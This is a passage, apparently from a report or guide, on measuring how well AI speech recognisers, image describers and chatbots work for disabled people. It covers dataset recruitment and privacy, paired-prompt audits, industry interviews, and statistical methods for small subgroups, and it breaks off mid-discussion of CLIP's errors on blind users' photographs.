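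Groups also shrink quickly when characteristics are combined. Five diagnoses, four levels of severity, two sexes and three age bands make 120 combinations. A collection of 959 people would average eight per combination, and many combinations would be empty. It makes more sense to choose in advance a few combinations where there is some reason to expect a failure. Women with severe dysarthria would be a reasonable choice if a recogniser had been trained mostly on men's speech.

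### Are disabled people too varied for categories?

Some critics doubt that any of these groupings can work. People with one diagnosis can differ more from each other than from people without it, many people have several disabilities, and some people's abilities change from day to day. On this view, a figure for "people with cerebral palsy" still hides differences between people, as the overall average does, only within a smaller group.

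Functional groups partly answer the objection because they sort people by what matters for the tool. They also account for people with several difficulties, since one person can belong to the groups for speech, hand use and vision. But people within a functional group still vary.

A fuller answer is to publish a result for each person. Hasegawa-Johnson and colleagues did this in a chart with one dot per speaker, which is how we know about the two people with rates of 67% and 93%. A report can also give the share of people for whom the tool is usable at all. Neither result requires the tester to group people by similarity.

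Reports still need groups, because a new user looking at 42 individual results can't tell which one theirs will resemble. Results for a group they recognise themselves in narrow the possibilities. The people in a group don't all have to be alike, as long as knowing the group improves the prediction. The best report would therefore show the spread of individual results within each group, and a person choosing a tool should still try it first.

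### How a project finds its speakers

Recruitment determines which of these people are tested. Volunteers for the Speech Accessibility Project register online and state their condition, and a speech therapist then meets them remotely to hear them speak. By October 2023, 746 people with Parkinson's disease had registered, and the therapists turned away 463 because their speech was within normal limits. This screening reserves the project's money for the speakers whom recognisers fail most often, but the resulting error rates don't describe everyone with Parkinson's disease.

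Therapists also check volunteers' internet connection, background noise, movement and understanding, and can train a relative or friend to help. They ask volunteers to talk as they would to their family after a long day, because many speak more clearly than usual when they know they're talking to a computer. Volunteers who can't read the sentences on screen can repeat them after a synthetic voice.

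The Speech Accessibility Project gives participants $180 in gift codes for 600 recordings, and a caregiver who helps can receive up to $90, according to its *Frequently asked questions*. Lingraphica's *Share Your Voice with the Speech Accessibility Project*, a recruitment notice for people who have had a stroke, estimates that the work takes about seven hours, so participants earn roughly $26 an hour. The project aims to recruit 400 people for each of five conditions. Paying all 2,000 would cost $360,000, plus up to $180,000 for caregivers. The total cost is higher because therapists screen the volunteers and rate 30 recordings from each, and trained listeners check every transcript.

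Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft fund the project together, and other developers can use the recordings if they sign an agreement.

The requirements leave out many people:

- Children can't take part, and neither can adults outside the United States and Puerto Rico.
- Residents of Illinois, Texas and Washington are excluded because of state privacy laws, even though the University of Illinois runs the project.
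- People with no internet access can't record.
- The notice for people who have had a stroke requires them to follow basic instructions and to read or repeat simple sentences, which some people with severe language difficulties after a stroke can't do.

Some conditions are also harder to recruit for than others. By July 2026 the project had recruited 420 speakers with Parkinson's disease, more than its goal, but only 97 who had had a stroke.

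### Who is in the data sets

The Speech Accessibility Project is unusually large. Among older collections of dysarthric speech, TORGO has eight dysarthric speakers, UA-Speech has 15 and a Tamil collection has 20. Studies in which disabled people try out a tool are often about as small. The sound recogniser study described earlier had 14 deaf and hard-of-hearing participants, and the diary study of image descriptions had 20 blind and low-vision participants. Samples of this size are enough to discover problems but rarely enough to compare groups.

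For tools that describe images, two well-known collections are ORBIT and VizWiz. The table compares them with the speech collection.

| Collection | Contributors | What they recorded | Main obstacle to results by group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech Accessibility Project | 959 in the version Moure and colleagues used; 1,236 by July 2026 | Set phrases and answers to questions | Race, sex and age released only as totals |
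| ORBIT | 67 blind and low-vision people | Phone videos of their own belongings | Too few people to divide much further |
| VizWiz | Over 11,000 blind people | Photographs and spoken questions, sent to an app that answered them | Contributors are anonymous |

VizWiz has by far the most people, and they took their photographs because they wanted an answer, so the images have the blur and poor framing of everyday use. But a tester can't use it to compare older people with younger ones, or people born blind with people who lost their sight recently. The speech project has fewer people and its recordings are less natural, but it has each speaker's diagnosis. ORBIT is good for studying individuals, because each contributor filmed objects that mattered to them.

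Another drawback of set phrases is that many speakers read the same ones, so a recogniser can learn the phrases themselves. When Hasegawa-Johnson and colleagues retrained a recogniser on the project's recordings, its word error rate for new speakers was 5.2% on sentences that appeared in the training data and 23.7% on other sentences. A company that tested only on sentences used in training would greatly overestimate how well its product works.

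Data sets collected from disabled people can also have the same gaps as other data sets. *Data Representativeness in Accessibility Datasets* (2022) audited what such data sets record about contributors' age, gender, race and disability. *Market shaping via digital public infrastructure for assistive technology* reviews this work and reports weak documentation and gaps in the representation of race and gender. It also notes that many public data sets for brain-computer interfaces, which let people control a device through brain signals, come from healthy volunteers. A developer could use such data to build a communication aid for paralysed people without testing it on anyone who needs it.

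Even good data can be hard to get, because many owners share it only on request. In *CANDOR*, the collections with open licences hold only about 10% of the dysarthric speakers. That share would be 26% without the Speech Accessibility Project, a very large collection with restricted access.

### Privacy, consent and custody

Accessibility Standards Canada warns that disability data can identify people, and this applies to recordings too. Software can recognise people by voice, but *CANDOR* cites research finding that dysarthric voices were about as easy to identify as healthy ones. The greater danger is that a disabled person may be one of very few people who fit a description. If a paper names the country, the condition, the hospital and the date of a study with one participant, anyone with that hospital's patient list can probably work out who it was.

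The team tested this on three people, each the only participant in a collection. They had software pick out each person's voice from about 2,300 others and counted how many of its matches were right. Between 2% and 14% were right for two people and 82% for the third, and the team could not determine why the third was so much higher. When the software had only one candidate, almost all its matches were right. The team therefore withheld institutions, countries and dates for these collections.

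This conflicts with reporting by group, because results for smaller groups are more informative but also reveal more about the people in them. If a hospital has one patient with Down syndrome who speaks Luganda, an error rate for "Luganda speakers with Down syndrome" is that patient's own result. A tester can merge the group with a similar one, leave out where the recordings came from, or ask the person for permission to publish.

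Consent forms have to allow data sharing from the start. Google's Project Euphonia has recorded about 3,000 people with atypical speech, but Hasegawa-Johnson and colleagues say the project can't share the recordings because the original consent form didn't allow it. A form that permits only non-commercial use would reassure some participants, but it would prevent companies from using the recordings to improve the products those participants need.

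The Speech Accessibility Project's consent form allows commercial use, but researchers must not try to identify anyone and must protect the data from theft. The University of Illinois stores the recordings, and recipients may not pass them on to anyone who hasn't signed the agreement. Participants can withdraw later, and researchers must leave their recordings out of future experiments, but withdrawal does not undo the training of existing models. Under the agreement that *CANDOR* describes, a trained model counts as a result rather than data if it contains almost none of the original recordings, and a company may keep using the model. A consent form should explain this limit on withdrawal in plain language.

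The Royal Society recommends paying disabled participants, making every step of recruitment accessible and telling participants what changed because of their help. Participants in the research for its report described a confidentiality agreement in a format they could not read and a survey with checkboxes they could not use. Such mistakes bias the sample, because the people who most need an accessible form are the first to drop out.

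### Simulated disability and synthetic data

Since real participants are expensive and hard to find, developers look for substitutes. The simplest is to have a nondisabled colleague wear a blindfold or slur their words. This can expose obvious faults, such as a button with no spoken label, but it can't show how well the tool works for disabled people. A sighted person in a blindfold lacks a blind person's years of practice with a screen reader, so they may struggle with tasks that blind users find easy. They also remember what their surroundings look like, so they may notice mistakes that a blind user would miss. Someone imitating dysarthria will produce what they think it sounds like, which may differ from how people with dysarthria speak.

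Developers can also generate synthetic data, for example by using software to make ordinary recordings sound dysarthric. This data can help them train a recogniser and check how it responds when only one feature, such as speed, changes. But a speech generator can reproduce only the patterns in its own data, so it is least reliable for people whose speech is rare. *CANDOR* leaves synthetic voices out of its count of speakers because they are new versions of people it has already counted. It also compares results on real and synthetic speech in Mandarin, the only non-English language with enough suitable recordings, and finds that the results differ sharply. The estimate from real speech was imprecise, but developers clearly can't treat a good score on synthetic speech as evidence about real speakers.

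### Paired prompts

Researchers often test chatbots with paired prompts, two questions that differ only in whether they mention a disability. Panda, Agarwal and Patel (2025) tested 21 language models this way in *AccessEval*. They used GPT-4o to help write 234 neutral questions on subjects such as education and finance, then made nine versions of each, one per type of disability. One neutral question was how parents can support their children's education at home, and one paired version was about children with vision impairments.

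Another language model rated the answers for qualities such as accuracy and completeness. Panda and colleagues found that the answer to the disability question scored at least 5% lower than the answer to the neutral one in 48% of pairs for speech impairments, 42% for hearing and mobility impairments, and 37% for vision impairments. Some mistakes were obvious, such as one model recommending captions to a person with a visual impairment and another suggesting a screen reader for someone with a hearing impairment.

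The percentages are harder to interpret. They count only the pairs in which the score fell, and random variation alone would lower many scores and raise about as many. Panda and colleagues also tested average scores and found statistically significant drops, which is better evidence. But the second question in each pair is usually harder, because a good answer to it needs specialist knowledge as well as everything a good general answer needs. A lower score may reflect that difficulty as well as bias.

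Panda and colleagues acknowledge that a language model generated the questions, that each test stopped after one answer, and that the model used as a judge may be biased, although its ratings agreed well with human ones. The models they tested are also well behind today's best. A more basic limit is that no disabled person used any of the chatbots for a task of their own. AccessEval can therefore show that a model gives poor advice about speech impairments, but not whether a person with a speech impairment can talk to it.

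A related audit, *Who Gets Left Behind?* (Dash, Bangera and colleagues, 2025), asked 17 models 35 general questions, such as how to make workplaces more accessible, and recorded which of the same nine types of disability each answer covered. The best model covered 64% of the types on average. Most models regularly mentioned vision, hearing and mobility, but few mentioned speech in more than 30% of their answers. These results are useful to anyone who relies on a chatbot to plan an accessible building, but they have the same limit, because the number of disabilities an answer mentions is weak evidence of whether the advice would help.

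All these substitutes are best used early, to find faults before asking disabled people to spend time on a test. They can't measure benefit because they don't show disabled people's outcomes with the system or without it.

### What happens inside companies

Two interview studies suggest that practitioners often settle for whatever groups and data are at hand. Madaio and colleagues worked with 33 people from ten teams at three technology companies, whose products included chatbots, text prediction and speech recognition. They interviewed a manager from each team, and seven of the teams then took part in workshops to plan a test of how well their system works for different groups.

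The teams wanted advice from experts and from people their systems might harm, but rarely had a way to get it, so they relied on their own experience to decide which groups mattered. Company privacy rules often prevented them from collecting demographic data. Several teams considered asking fellow employees to volunteer theirs, although one participant pointed out that this would cover only "people who type like us, talk like us". A software company is unlikely to employ many people with severe dysarthria. Commercial pressure also affected which groups they chose, because teams prioritized paying customers and had to launch products quickly in many countries.

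For *Accessibility People, You Go Work on That Thing of Yours over There*, Moharana, Bennett and colleagues (2025) interviewed 25 people who worked on AI at one large software company. Several said that safety evaluations concentrated on traits such as race and gender. One safety analyst said the team's priorities included gender, race and religion, "but we never focused on disability". The company had long-standing accessibility guidelines, but these mostly covered problems such as missing captions or image descriptions. Separate rules covered harmful AI output, and staff were often unsure which rules applied to a problem involving AI and disability, or who should pay to fix it.

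Even teams that wanted to recruit disabled people found it difficult. One team aimed for 10% disabled participants, which meant two people with any kind of disability in a study of 20. The company's standard recruitment form had only three questions about disability, too few to find people with a particular need. Another team wanted to study employees who used assistive technology, but the approval process, which was meant to protect disabled people, took so long that the team had moved on to other work by the time approval came.

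A data scientist in the same study described finding unintelligible speech recordings. A colleague said they probably came from people with speech disabilities. Nobody could confirm this, and nobody knew what to do with the recordings, so the data scientist left them out of the analysis. Suppose 5% of a company's recordings are like this, and its recogniser gets 90% of the words wrong in them and 8% wrong in the rest. Leaving them out lowers the overall error rate from 12.1% to 8%, which makes the product look a third better and removes the people it helps least from the results. A tester who can't analyse such recordings should at least report how many there were.

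Neither study can show how common these problems are across the industry. Both relied on small numbers of volunteers, and Moharana and colleagues worked at the company they were studying. People who volunteer for such interviews probably care about the subject more than their colleagues do, so practice elsewhere may well be worse. One research manager in the 2025 study argued that teams should budget for disabled participants from the start of a project, instead of assuming somebody else will pay later.

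## Calculating differences when groups are small

Even a team that budgets for disabled participants from the start may test only a few people in some groups. It can still calculate the gap between groups, but the result depends on the formula, what the team counts as one observation, and chance.

### Difference, ratio and worst-group score

If e(g) is the error rate for group g, three common summaries are:

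difference = highest e(g) − lowest e(g)

ratio = highest e(g) / lowest e(g)

worst-group score = highest e(g)

They can rank the same systems in different orders. In *Benchmarking Commercial Speech Recognition and Multimodal Large Language Models on Dysarthric Speech*, Alsayegh and Masood tested eight commercial services on TORGO, the small collection mentioned in the previous section. Five of its eight dysarthric speakers have cerebral palsy and three have ALS. TORGO classes the dysarthria as mild in two speakers, moderate in two and severe in four. Alsayegh and Masood excluded recordings of one or two words, leaving 732. They capped each recording's error rate at 100% and averaged over recordings. They ran the test in September 2025, so current versions of these services may do better.

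| Service | Mild | Moderate | Severe | Difference (points) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AssemblyAI | 1.7% | 18.2% | 51.8% | 50.1 | 30 |
| Whisper large-v3 | 1.6% | 17.7% | 52.9% | 51.3 | 32 |
| GPT-4o | 0.9% | 17.9% | 60.1% | 59.2 | 69 |
| Deepgram Nova-3 Medical | 3.1% | 23.8% | 63.9% | 60.8 | 21 |
| Deepgram Nova-3 | 2.8% | 21.8% | 64.0% | 61.2 | 23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.3% | 22.5% | 65.7% | 63.4 | 28 |
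| GPT-4o Mini | 1.4% | 25.5% | 66.0% | 64.6 | 47 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7.6% | 31.6% | 68.8% | 61.3 | 9 |

The leading services made one or two errors per 100 words on mild dysarthria, but every service had an error rate above 51% on severe dysarthria.

Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest error rate in all three groups, but anyone who judged fairness by ratios would pick it. Its ratio is by far the lowest because it also did relatively badly on mild dysarthria. Ratios are unstable when the lowest rate is close to zero. One more error per 100 words on mild dysarthria would cut GPT-4o's ratio from 69 to 32, and few users would notice the change. The ratio also depends on whether testers count errors or successes. Whisper made 32 times as many errors on severe dysarthria as on mild, but its accuracy (100% minus the error rate) was only about twice as high on mild.

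The difference is easier to interpret because it gives the number of extra errors per 100 words. However, a developer can shrink it by making the system worse for the best-served group. The worst-group score improves only if the system gets better for whichever group is worst served, but it doesn't measure how well the system works for everyone else.

The same formulas work for benefit, except that the worst-group score is the lowest b(g). The difference formula gives the benefit gap defined earlier. Ratios of benefits are best avoided because a benefit can be zero or negative. In the earlier four-group example, the ratio would be a meaningless 30 / −10 = −3.

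### Counting people instead of recordings

Whisper's 52.9% for severe dysarthria is an average over 284 recordings, whose error rates have a standard deviation of 35.8 points. The usual 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the average. A standard error is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of observations:

1.96 × 35.8 / √284 = 4.2 points

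This gives a range of about 49% to 57%. But the calculation assumes 284 independent observations, and the recordings came from only four people. If Whisper struggles with one of a person's sentences, it will probably struggle with the next. Its average error rates for the four were 53.8%, 49.0%, 41.0% and 69.9%. To estimate how it would do for other people with severe dysarthria, a tester should treat each person as one observation:

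mean = (53.8 + 49.0 + 41.0 + 69.9) / 4 = 53.4

standard deviation = √[(0.4² + 4.4² + 12.4² + 16.5²) / 3] = 12.2

standard error = 12.2 / √4 = 6.1

interval = 53.4 ± 3.18 × 6.1 = 53.4 ± 19.4

The multiplier rises from 1.96 to 3.18, the value from the t distribution with three degrees of freedom, because four people give only a rough estimate of how much people vary. The interval is now 34% to 73%, so Whisper might get anywhere from a third to nearly three quarters of the words wrong for an average person with severe dysarthria. The narrower interval is roughly right only for predicting how Whisper would do on more sentences from the same four people.

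Even ±19 understates the uncertainty, because it assumes the four speakers are a random sample of everyone with severe dysarthria. They also didn't all read the same sentences, and one contributed only 20 recordings, compared with 84 to 91 for each of the others. Alsayegh and Masood therefore call their comparisons descriptive and ran no significance tests on them.

A standard formula shows how much information repeated recordings add:

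effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here n is the number of recordings, m the number per person, and ρ the share of the variation that comes from differences between people. For Whisper on severe dysarthria, ρ is roughly 0.1. With 71 recordings per person on average, the effective sample size is 284 / (1 + 70 × 0.1), or about 36. More recordings from the same four people could never raise it above 4 / 0.1 = 40. If 71 people had recorded four sentences each, the same number of recordings would give an effective sample size of about 218. A tester who can collect only a fixed number of recordings should usually spread them over as many people as possible.

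With many speakers, testers can use a bootstrap. They draw speakers at random from the sample, putting each one back before the next draw, until they have as many as they started with. They then recalculate the average from all the recordings of the people drawn, and repeat this thousands of times. The interval is the middle 95% of the results. Moure and colleagues used a bootstrap for their 437 speakers. The method works badly with four speakers because the draws can never include anyone unlike them, and for Whisper it would give an interval of only about ±10 points.

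An average can also describe individual recordings poorly. Across all eight services, 10% of the severe recordings came out perfectly and 28% reached the 100% cap. Someone choosing a tool would want to know both shares, because a person whose sentences come out either perfect or useless can repeat the useless ones.

### Measuring changes in the same people

Small samples are much more informative when each person tries both versions of a system. Alsayegh and Masood also ran GPT-4o Mini with an instruction to expect dysarthric speech and transcribe it word for word in English. Without the instruction, the model had sometimes produced fluent text in another language.

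For the four people with severe dysarthria, the average error rate without the instruction was 67.6%, with an interval of ±20 points. The instruction lowered their individual rates by 11.9, 13.2, 7.2 and 11.7 points. The average improvement is 11.0 points and the standard deviation is 2.6, so the interval is 3.18 × 2.6 / √4, or about ±4 points. The instruction therefore probably helps, even though four people are too few to show how accurate the model is on severe dysarthria.

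Benefit is also a change within a person if everyone does the task both with the system and with their best alternative. A tester may therefore be able to show that a small group benefits without being able to say precisely how well its members do. Comparing the benefits of two groups is harder, since the uncertainty in both groups matters:

standard error of the gap = √(SE₁² + SE₂²)

If the standard error is 3 points for one group's benefit and 4 points for the other's, the standard error of the gap between them is 5 points. The gap must then be about 10 points for its 95% interval to exclude zero.

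### Gaps produced by chance

Suppose five groups have the same true error rate, 20%, and each completes 50 independent trials, such as 50 people each trying one task. The standard error for each group is √(0.2 × 0.8 / 50), or 5.7 points. By chance alone, the expected gap between the highest and lowest results is about 2.33 standard errors, or 13 points. A typical report would show the best group at about 13% and the worst at about 27%, and a reader might conclude that the system fails one group twice as often as another. A gap of 22 points or more would occur about one time in 20.

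The table gives the expected gap for other numbers of groups, again with a true rate of 20% for everyone.

| Number of groups | 50 trials per group | 200 trials per group |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 points | 3 points |
| 5 | 13 points | 7 points |
| 10 | 17 points | 9 points |
| 20 | 21 points | 11 points |

The measured difference between the best and worst groups tends to exceed the true one, because chance errors help determine which groups come out best and worst. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, tested six summaries of differences between groups, including the best-to-worst difference and ratio, and found that all six overstate the true differences on average. In their simulations, which divided 5,000 people equally into between five and 150 groups, the overstatement grew with the number of groups. A company that sorts its users into 40 language groups and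 15 age groups could therefore find a bigger gap by language than by age even if the true differences were the same.

For one of the six, the variance, they give an exact correction. The variance is the average squared distance of the group results from their mean, with the sum divided by the number of groups minus one. On average, the observed variance equals the true variance plus the average squared standard error, so testers can subtract the second part:

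corrected variance = observed variance − average of SE(g)²

Take five groups with 50 trials each and error rates of 12%, 16%, 20%, 24% and 28%. The observed variance is (64 + 16 + 0 + 16 + 64) / 4 = 40. The squared standard errors average 31.4, and subtracting this leaves a corrected variance of 8.6. The typical spread between groups is the square root of the variance, so it falls from 6.3 points to 2.9. If the corrected variance is negative, testers report zero.

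This corrects the estimate, but a confidence interval needs a second correction. A bootstrap resamples results that already contain chance variation, which adds another round of it. For a group with error rate Y and n trials, Lum and colleagues therefore subtract a larger amount in each bootstrap sample:

2Y(1 − Y)/n − Y(1 − Y)/n²

With Y at 20% and n at 50, this is almost twice the first correction. They tested the double correction on 100 simulated groups that all had the same true performance. Intervals meant to contain the true variance 95% of the time never did so without the second correction, but did more than 99% of the time with it. When true performance differed and the groups were equal in size, the double correction raised the share of intervals containing the true variance from 68% to 95%.

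Lum and colleagues worry that exaggerated gaps will lead developers to change a model that treats groups equally and make it worse for everyone. For assistive AI, missing a real gap may do more harm than a false alarm, because it leaves people with a tool that fails them, while a false alarm leads to another round of testing. Variance can also hide a single badly served group. If 19 groups have the same error rate and the twentieth is 30 points worse, the standard deviation is under 7 points. The corrected variance is therefore most useful for checking whether groups differ at all, and developers still need the results for each group to find which one has the problem.

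### Ten recordings at the most severe level

Moure and colleagues also broke their results down by severity. They averaged each recording's ratings on the seven-point clinical scale and rounded to the nearest whole number. No recording averaged 6 or 7.

| Average severity | Recordings | Qwen3-ASR | Whisper large-v3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,519 | 4.4% | 5.1% |
| 2 | 7,111 | 11.3% | 12.6% |
| 3 | 1,436 | 35.7% | 36.2% |
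| 4 | 142 | 47.7% | 48.3% |
| 5 | 10 | 73.6% | 80.5% |

The error rate is highest at level 5, which has only ten recordings. Together they add 0.07 percentage points to Qwen3-ASR's overall rate of 13.4%. The cut-offs also matter a great deal when a group is this small. In another breakdown in the same study, which uses different cut-offs, 21 recordings count as severe.

If the ten recordings came from ten different people, and the results varied as much as Whisper's did on severe dysarthria in TORGO, the interval around 73.6% would be about ±26 points. We could still conclude that Qwen3-ASR does worse at level 5 than at levels 1 to 3, but not that it does worse at level 5 than at level 4. If the ten recordings came from one or two people, even the conclusion about levels 1 to 3 would apply only to those people.

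The usual formula fails when a small group has no errors. If ten people try a task and all succeed, the standard error is √(0 × 1 / 10) = 0, which suggests certainty. But if the true failure rate were 26%, ten people in a row would still succeed about one time in 20. Testers should use an exact or Wilson interval for such counts. Standard statistics software can calculate both.

### Borrowing information from other groups

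Testers often leave out groups this small or merge them into "other". In *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups*, Herlihy, Truong and colleagues (2024) suggest estimating a model's performance for each small group partly from data on related groups. Their main example is a model that predicts which diabetes patients will soon return to hospital. The test set of 5,000 patients included only six Hispanic women over 80, and eight of the 32 combinations of race, age and gender had fewer than ten patients.

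The method starts from the observed result for each group. It then fits an equation in which a group's result is the sum of a baseline, an effect for each of its traits, and an effect for that exact combination of traits. It can also include other explanations, such as the average number of earlier hospital visits. The software chooses the effects that minimise:

sum over groups of (estimate − observed result)² / SE² + λ × (sum of the absolute sizes of the effects)

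The first part keeps estimates close to the data, especially for large groups, whose standard errors are small. The second part is a penalty, called the lasso, which pushes an effect to zero unless the data support it. Each group's estimate equals its observed result when λ is zero, and all groups get the same estimate when λ is very large. Herlihy and colleagues choose λ by fitting the equation to part of the data and checking how well it predicts the rest.

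They checked the method by repeatedly drawing samples of 5,000 from data on about 74,000 hospital admissions. Its estimates were considerably closer to the full-data results than estimates calculated separately for each group, especially for groups of 25 or fewer. Its confidence intervals were up to 20% narrower and still contained the true value about as often as they should.

*SureMap* (Khodak, Mackey and colleagues, 2024) extends the idea to several organisations that use the same model. Each can use the others' results to improve its own estimates, and they need to share only group averages, group sizes and a measure of variability. That could suit clinics that can't share patients' recordings. In one test, Khodak and colleagues split a public collection of speech among 20 simulated customers of a small version of Whisper and compared groups by age and sex. When each customer had little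 data, their estimates were two to three and a half times as accurate as results calculated separately for each group.

### When pooling hides a real outlier

Pooling assumes that small groups resemble the groups they borrow from. A simpler relative of these methods, called empirical Bayes, shows what happens when they don't:

estimate = overall mean + w × (observed result − overall mean)

w = T² / (T² + SE²)

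T is the standard deviation of the true rates across groups. Suppose people fail 20% of tasks on average and T is 5 points. In one group, six of ten people fail. If individual results have a standard deviation of 40 points, SE² is 1,600 / 10 = 160, so w is 25 / (25 + 160), or 0.14. The estimate for the group is 20 + 0.14 × 40, or about 25%. If the group's true rate is 60%, pooling has made the estimate about 35 points too low. With the same observed rate, the estimate would be 44% for a group of 100 people and 58% for a group of 1,000.

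The raw count is already a reason to doubt the pooled estimate, because a group with a true failure rate of 20% would produce six or more failures in ten less than 1% of the time. A tester who sees such a mismatch should publish both figures together and recruit more people from that group.

Combinations of traits are a particular risk. In *Gender Shades*, the Face++ error rate for lighter-skinned men was 0.8%. Adding the separate effects of gender (5.2 points) and skin colour (−0.1 points) predicts a rate of 5.9% for darker-skinned women, but the actual rate was 34.5%. Herlihy and colleagues' equation has a separate effect for each combination, so it could detect this gap in a sample with about 270 darker-skinned women, like that one. With six darker-skinned women and two errors, the penalty would probably remove most of the effect.

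Khodak and colleagues warn that their method is biased towards "less disparity" and could make a system look fairer than it is, so readers should also examine the confidence intervals. Both methods assume that individual results vary by the same amount in every group. For Whisper on TORGO, the standard deviation was 5.6 points for mild dysarthria and 35.8 for severe. Using an average of the two would make results for severe dysarthria look more certain than they are.

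Neither paper tested its method on groups defined by disability, so testers should be careful about what they pool. Errors rise steadily with severity, so it would make little sense to pull the 73.6% at level 5 towards the overall rate of 13.4%. A straight line through levels 2, 3 and 4 predicts about 68% for level 5, which is a far better starting point. A tester without a plausible pattern like this is better off reporting the raw result and its wide interval.

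### Testing many groups at once

With a 5% threshold, an average of one comparison in 20 will look significant even if no group differs from the others. A tester who makes 20 independent comparisons has a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of at least one false alarm.

The strictest common remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of comparisons. With five comparisons, a p-value must be below 0.01. The Benjamini–Hochberg method is more lenient. It ranks the m p-values from smallest to largest and compares the k-th with a limit of 0.05 × k / m. The largest p-value that passes counts as significant, and so do all smaller ones. Suppose the p-values are 0.004, 0.018, 0.027, 0.20 and 0.60. The limits are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05, so the first three pass, while only the first would pass Bonferroni. The method is designed to keep false alarms to at most 5% of the findings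 on average. It is usually the better choice when the next step is only to test a group again.

Moure and colleagues applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction to the 50 comparisons in their main experiment on clinical prompts. They also retrained Voxtral-Small on the recordings and tested whether adding the clinical profile helped each of four diagnoses and three severity groups. The error rate fell from 15.2% to 14.1% for speakers with Down syndrome (p = 0.044) and from 3.1% to 3.0% for mildly affected speech (p = 0.033). Under the same correction, the smallest of the seven p-values would have to be below 0.007 to pass on its own, and none of the seven meets the threshold for its rank. The improvement for Down syndrome is worth testing again on new speakers, but it is too uncertain to be a reason for choosing a system.

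Their main experiment has the opposite problem, because with 11,218 recordings even a negligible change can be statistically significant. The full clinical profile raised the error rate of one model, Audio Flamingo 3, by 0.1 percentage points, with a p-value below 0.0001. A p-value therefore can't replace the size of the gap and its interval.

Testers can reduce the problem by naming a few important comparisons in advance. They can still explore others, as long as they report those comparisons as exploratory and check any surprising gap with new people, since regression to the mean will shrink many such gaps.

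### Planning how many people to test

Before recruiting, testers should decide how small a gap would matter to users. For an 80% chance of detecting a gap between two groups at the 5% threshold, a common approximation is:

people per group = 16 × SD² / gap²

SD is the standard deviation of people's individual averages. If it is 12.2 points, as it was for Whisper's four speakers, detecting a 10-point gap takes 16 × 149 / 100, or about 24 people per group. Halving the gap to 5 points quadruples the number to about 95. Two groups of four people would reliably reveal only gaps of about 24 points or more.

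The standard deviation is itself a rough estimate, because data from four speakers are compatible with a true value anywhere from about 7 to 45 points. If it is 20, detecting a 10-point gap takes 64 people per group. A cautious tester would plan for 64, or test a first batch and then recalculate. Planning several comparisons also raises the number of people needed. With ten comparisons and a Bonferroni correction, the 16 in the formula becomes about 27, and the required group size rises from 24 to 40.

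A group's size in the population hardly affects the sample needed, so a condition that affects 5,000 people needs nearly as large a sample as one that affects five million. A tester with room for 120 people and five groups should therefore aim for about 24 in each, then weight the results if they need an average for all users. At the $180 that the Speech Accessibility Project pays each participant, 120 people would cost $21,600 before screening and transcription. Someone measuring benefit can use the same formula with the standard deviation of individual benefits, which may be much smaller.

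### What to publish when a group is too small

Sometimes a tester finds only three people with Down syndrome, which is too few for a reliable average. The report can still give the number of people and recordings, the individual results, and a statement of what they can't show. For example, it could say, "The three speakers with Down syndrome had error rates of 14%, 22% and 61%. This is too few people to estimate an average or to compare with other groups." If the individual results could identify someone who hasn't agreed to publication, the report can say that the results exist but are private. If nobody from a group took part, the report should say "not tested".

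Describing what went wrong is also useful. One person's recordings can show that a recogniser switches languages or cuts off slow speakers, even though they can't show how often this happens to others.

Readers may treat three results as if they were 300, which is a good reason to leave out the group's average and keep the group out of any ranking. They may also take the lack of a significant gap as evidence of fairness. Herlihy and colleagues detected no difference between groups in how often their hospital model missed patients who would return, but concluded that their samples were too small to tell whether the model worked equally well for everyone.

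Leaving the group out is worse than either risk. Someone with level 5 speech who saw only the overall error rate would expect Qwen3-ASR to get about one word in seven wrong, but the little evidence available suggests it would get nearly three in four wrong.

Results from small groups are more useful when they can be combined. If five teams each tested four different people with severe dysarthria in the same way, and people varied as much as in TORGO, the interval for all 20 would be about ±6 points, instead of ±19 for four. This is only possible if each team publishes its results, even for only four people.

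## Finding the cause of a difference and testing a remedy

A developer who is sure that a gap is not due to chance may still not know what to fix. A speech recogniser may do badly for one group because its training data included few people like them, because they use worse microphones, or because they read harder sentences in the test. Each cause needs a different remedy. The developer also needs to test the remedy, since a plausible one can do nothing or make things worse.

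### Why CLIP failed on blind people's photographs

CLIP is an OpenAI model trained on web images and their captions to match pictures with text, and developers have built it into many other systems. *Explaining CLIP's performance disparities on data from blind/low vision users* (Massiceti, Longden and colleagues, 2023) examines why it works less well for blind people. CLIP is now an old model, but the study's method applies equally well to new ones.

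To label a photograph, CLIP turns the photograph and each possible label into lists of numbers, then picks the label whose numbers are most similar to the photograph's. Massiceti and colleagues tested 25 versions of CLIP, which differed in size and training data. They used the same test format for ORBIT and VizWiz, the two collections from blind and low-vision people, and for two collections of web photographs. On average, accuracy was 15 percentage points lower on the photographs from blind and low-vision people than on the web photographs. The gap was 6.7 points for the best version and 22.8 for the worst.

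They looked for causes in the objects people photographed, the quality of the photographs and the words for the objects.

To study the objects, they set up pairs of tasks, each with 20 possible answers. In one task the right answer was something that assists blind people, such as a guide cane, and in the other it was an ordinary object, such as keys. Blind users took the photographs in both tasks, so who held the camera could not explain a difference in accuracy. When the object appeared alone, CLIP recognised 58.9% of ordinary objects and 41.8% of assistive ones. In cluttered scenes the figures were 50.9% and 25.8%. Braille note-takers, talking book devices and liquid level indicators were among the worst recognised.

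They then searched the captions in three large public training sets. After adjusting for the number of names they searched for, they found mentions of disability objects 16 to 17 times less often than mentions of ordinary ones. In the largest set, which has 2.3 billion captions, the average name for a disability object appeared about 320 times, and the average name for an ordinary object about 5,000 times.

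These counts help explain why more training data raised accuracy for both kinds of object but left the gap between them roughly constant. The largest set has almost six times as many captions as the smallest, but only about four times as many mentions of each kind of object. A model trained on the largest set therefore has more examples of both guide canes and keys, but in much the same proportion.

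Photograph quality was harder to study because problems occur together. A blurred photograph is often dark as well, so comparing blurred photographs with sharp ones would partly measure the effect of darkness. Massiceti and colleagues used logistic regression, which estimates the effect of each feature while holding the others fixed:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = a + b₁ × blur + b₂ × lighting + … + d × disability object + c₁ × blur × disability object + …

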